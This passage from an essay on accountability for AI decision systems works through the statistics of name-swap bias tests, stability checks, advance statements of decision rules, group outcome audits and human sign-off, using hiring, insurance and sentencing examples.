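where n is the number of runs for each version, p is the overall share of yes answers, and d is the gap she wants to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no gap. The 0.84 gives her an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size d if there is one.

In the résumé experiment by Macar and colleagues, about 46% of the model's answers were yes. At that rate, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4968 / 0.0004, or about 9,700 runs per version, to detect a gap of 2 percentage points.

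| Gap to detect | Runs for each version |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 |
| 5 points | 1,560 |
| 2 points | 9,700 |
| 1 point | 38,900 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many runs. No human employer could take the test for a 2-point gap, because spending ten minutes on each of the 19,400 applications would take her about a year and a half of full-time work, and she would soon recognise the résumé.

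No test can show that a factor has exactly zero influence. If the auditor runs each version 390 times and finds no difference, the true gap could still be as large as 7 percentage points in either direction. With 9,700 runs of each version, the margin shrinks to about 1.4 points. A rule that a forbidden factor must have "no influence" therefore needs a stated tolerance and a minimum number of runs, or a company could pass by testing too little.

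A gap that is too small to detect in one case can show up across many. With 100 runs per version on one résumé, luck would easily hide a 2-point gap, and even many more runs would reveal little about other résumés. The same test on 97 résumés gives 9,700 runs per version and an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of that size, if the gap is the same for every résumé. If the gap varies between résumés with a standard deviation of 5 points, for example, the chance falls to about 63%. Running 9,700 different résumés once per version would avoid nearly all of this loss.

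Small gaps matter when a model handles many people. Suppose it invites 46% of applicants with one kind of name and 44% of equally qualified applicants with another. Among 100,000 applicants in the second group, about 2,000 miss an interview because of their names. But 56,000 are rejected, so if the bias never helps anyone in this group, the chance that a given rejected applicant is one of the 2,000 is about 1 in 28. An auditor can therefore prove the bias without being able to tell any particular applicant that it caused her rejection.

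When a decision depends on many redundant factors, a test that records only yes or no can miss the influence of one of them. The employer's scoring involves no chance, so the applicant who shares a surname with the head of department gets an interview every time, with or without the 0.15 points for the surname. Those points change the outcome only for people whose totals would otherwise fall between −0.15 and 0. An auditor who can see the scores can find the points with one comparison, so it is reasonable to demand access to scores wherever a system produces them.

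The test also covers only what the auditor changes. If she swaps the names but leaves the postcode, the college and the hobbies, a model that infers race from those details will pass. If she changes them too, she may alter something relevant to the job, such as the quality of a degree course.

### Stability when irrelevant details change

An applicant can also reasonably demand that her result not depend on the typeface of her letter, the order in which she lists her hobbies, or whether she writes "began" or "started". Auditors can test many such changes at once without suspecting any particular one. These tests catch arbitrary influences that a list of forbidden factors would miss, since nobody would think to include typeface on the list.

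If a model returns a yes on the same résumé in 46% of runs, two runs will give different answers about half the time. The employer could fix this by running the model 101 times on each application and taking the majority answer, but that could enlarge a small bias. Suppose that, on an evenly balanced application, the model returns a yes in 51% of runs with one name and 49% with another. Under the majority rule, the first name gets a yes about 58% of the time and the second about 42%, so the gap grows from 2 points to 16.

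Stability is therefore no substitute for testing forbidden factors. A model that always deducts points for the same surname is perfectly stable.

Someone also has to decide which details are irrelevant, and these can vary from case to case. A model that normally counted inexperience against applicants would be right to count it in their favor for the firm that wanted newcomers to test its software.

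### Reasons on record before the cases arrive

A company that can't list the reasons for each decision can still state in advance which considerations count, whether each counts for or against, and which must not count. It then needs to test this statement on later cases. Someone who has read it but hasn't seen the model's answers predicts the next few hundred decisions, and the company compares her predictions with the model's decisions.

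Someone who uses a statement about how the model decides to predict its decisions has to do better than a simple guess. If the model rejects 90% of applicants, always predicting rejection is right 90% of the time. The statement also has to be specific enough to be wrong. No later case can contradict "We consider overall fit," because it doesn't imply any particular decision.

A model can help draft the statement by reporting its own weights, but even the better reports in the Macbeth experiments matched the choices only roughly. The important step is checking the statement against decisions, which works the same way whether the model, an engineer or the personnel department wrote it.

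Requiring a company to state its rule in advance makes it harder for the company to change its story later. Babic and colleagues describe a hospital that promises to treat the sickest patients first, finds that this produces a racial imbalance, and switches halfway through to treating the poorest first. The final totals may look balanced, but the hospital at least owes people an account of the switch. If it had recorded its rule beforehand, everyone could see when the rule changed. An advance statement would also have exposed the employer who put a surname under "references" after seeing whose result she had to explain.

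Prediction tests can easily miss small influences, though. Suppose the published considerations predict 950 of the next 1,000 decisions. A 2-percentage-point bias would change at most about 20 decisions, and all of those could be among the 50 they fail to predict. Also, if experience and knowledge of the trade's terms usually go together, a statement that names experience will predict well even if the model responds only to knowledge of the terms.

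### Checking the results for groups

An outcome audit compares what happens to different groups of real people, such as the share of applicants from each who get an interview. It includes the effects of postcodes, colleges and anything else that a name-swapping test leaves unchanged. The auditor doesn't need to know how the system works or which cues it uses, so the method also works for decisions made by people, such as the police stops in New York.

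An audit can reveal a gap between groups but not its cause, because real groups differ in many ways at once. Babic and colleagues imagine a hospital that treats the sickest patients first and refuses Black patients four times as often as White ones. White patients may be sicker, or the hospital may be worse at detecting illness in Black patients, so someone has to investigate the cause. Name-swapping isolates one factor but misses its proxies, whose effects show up in an audit. An auditor who uses both methods can learn more than from either alone.

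An average can also hide biases that cancel out. If a model favours men by 2 points for warehouse jobs and women by 2 points for office jobs, and equal numbers apply for each, the overall gap is zero. The auditor has to check each kind of job separately, with a large sample for each.

Most employers don't have enough applicants for this. A firm that receives 300 applications a year would need decades to detect a 2-point gap. The supplier of a model that hundreds of firms use could detect it within months if the firms shared their records. Because the copies behave alike, evidence from one firm's applicants is also relevant to other firms that use the model in the same way. A duty to audit therefore makes more sense for the supplier than for a small employer.

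### Someone who adopts the decision

Accountability can also demand that a named person adopt the decision as her own and answer for it. An article on Verfassungsblog, a website about constitutional law, recommends this approach for public authorities. It argues that decisions made with AI should meet the same standard of explanation as decisions made by people. The authority then remains fully responsible, and anyone affected can question it in ordinary language.

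Requiring a person to sign off on a model's decisions achieves little by itself. Suppose a personnel manager considers an applicant one of the best three, but the model leaves the applicant off the shortlist. The model may be using relevant information that the manager missed, or it may be biased. If the manager can't find out why the model excluded the applicant, she has no good way to choose between its decision and her own judgment. If she follows the model and it turns out to have discriminated, it also seems unfair to blame her for something she had no way of knowing.

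A decision-maker who uses a model's recommendation can answer for the decision only if she has other reasons that would support it on their own. One check is to delete every mention of the model from her letter explaining the decision and see whether the remaining reasons still support it. But people are good at finding reasons for a conclusion they already have, so she could write a letter that passes this check for almost any recommendation. It is safer for her to record her own judgment before she sees the model's.

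The employer should also count how often she overrules the model. If she never does, either the model is excellent or she has stopped checking, as the recruiters with the more accurate system seem to have done. Slipping in a few recommendations known to be wrong would show which.

Buijsman suggests changing the model's role so that nobody has to explain its output. For example, a health insurer's system could score each claim and automatically pay those above a threshold. An employee examines the rest without the system's help, and the employer tells her that these are complicated cases that need a person's attention. She approves many of them. Everyone whose claim fails can get reasons from the employee who rejected it.

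Having an employee decide the claims that a model doesn't automatically approve protects people from unexplained rejections, but the model can still affect who gets paid. Suppose two groups have equally good claims, and the model approves 70% of the first group's claims and 60% of the second's. If the employee approves half of the remaining claims, 85% of the first group and 80% of the second get paid. Her reasons for each rejection may be sound, but they won't include the 10-point gap in automatic approvals. This arrangement therefore needs both an audit of the automatic approvals and a person to explain the rejections.

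### When to keep the system out

Sometimes accountability should demand that nobody use such a system to make the decision. The tests described so far protect people as members of groups, or protect future applicants, but they don't give a particular person something to dispute. A prisoner who appeals against a sentence needs the judge's account of the case so that he can look for errors in it. Evidence that the court's sentences are fair on average would not help him.

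The claim to reasons is strongest when the decision does serious harm to one person, when she could correct a mistake if she knew about it, and when someone is exercising authority over her. Sentencing, the removal of a child from its parents, and the refusal of a benefit that someone needs to live on all meet these conditions. The claim is weaker when the result is easy to check, as with subtraction.

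Refusing to use the system has drawbacks, and the person who replaces it may be no better, as the studies of family doctors and stockbrokers suggest. If the system diagnoses diseases more accurately than doctors can, patients may reasonably prefer its diagnoses even without reasons. A ban makes sense only if the replacement provides reasons that people can check.

A short points system, rather than holistic judgment, can sometimes replace a method that has no short list of reasons. Where the relevant facts are already numbers or yes-or-no answers, such a system can be close to the best available method, as Dawes found with equal weights. An applicant can see her score on every item, check it and dispute it. X-rays, covering letters and other material that needs interpretation can't be scored this way directly, but a person can interpret them and be questioned about each item before anyone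 adds up the points.
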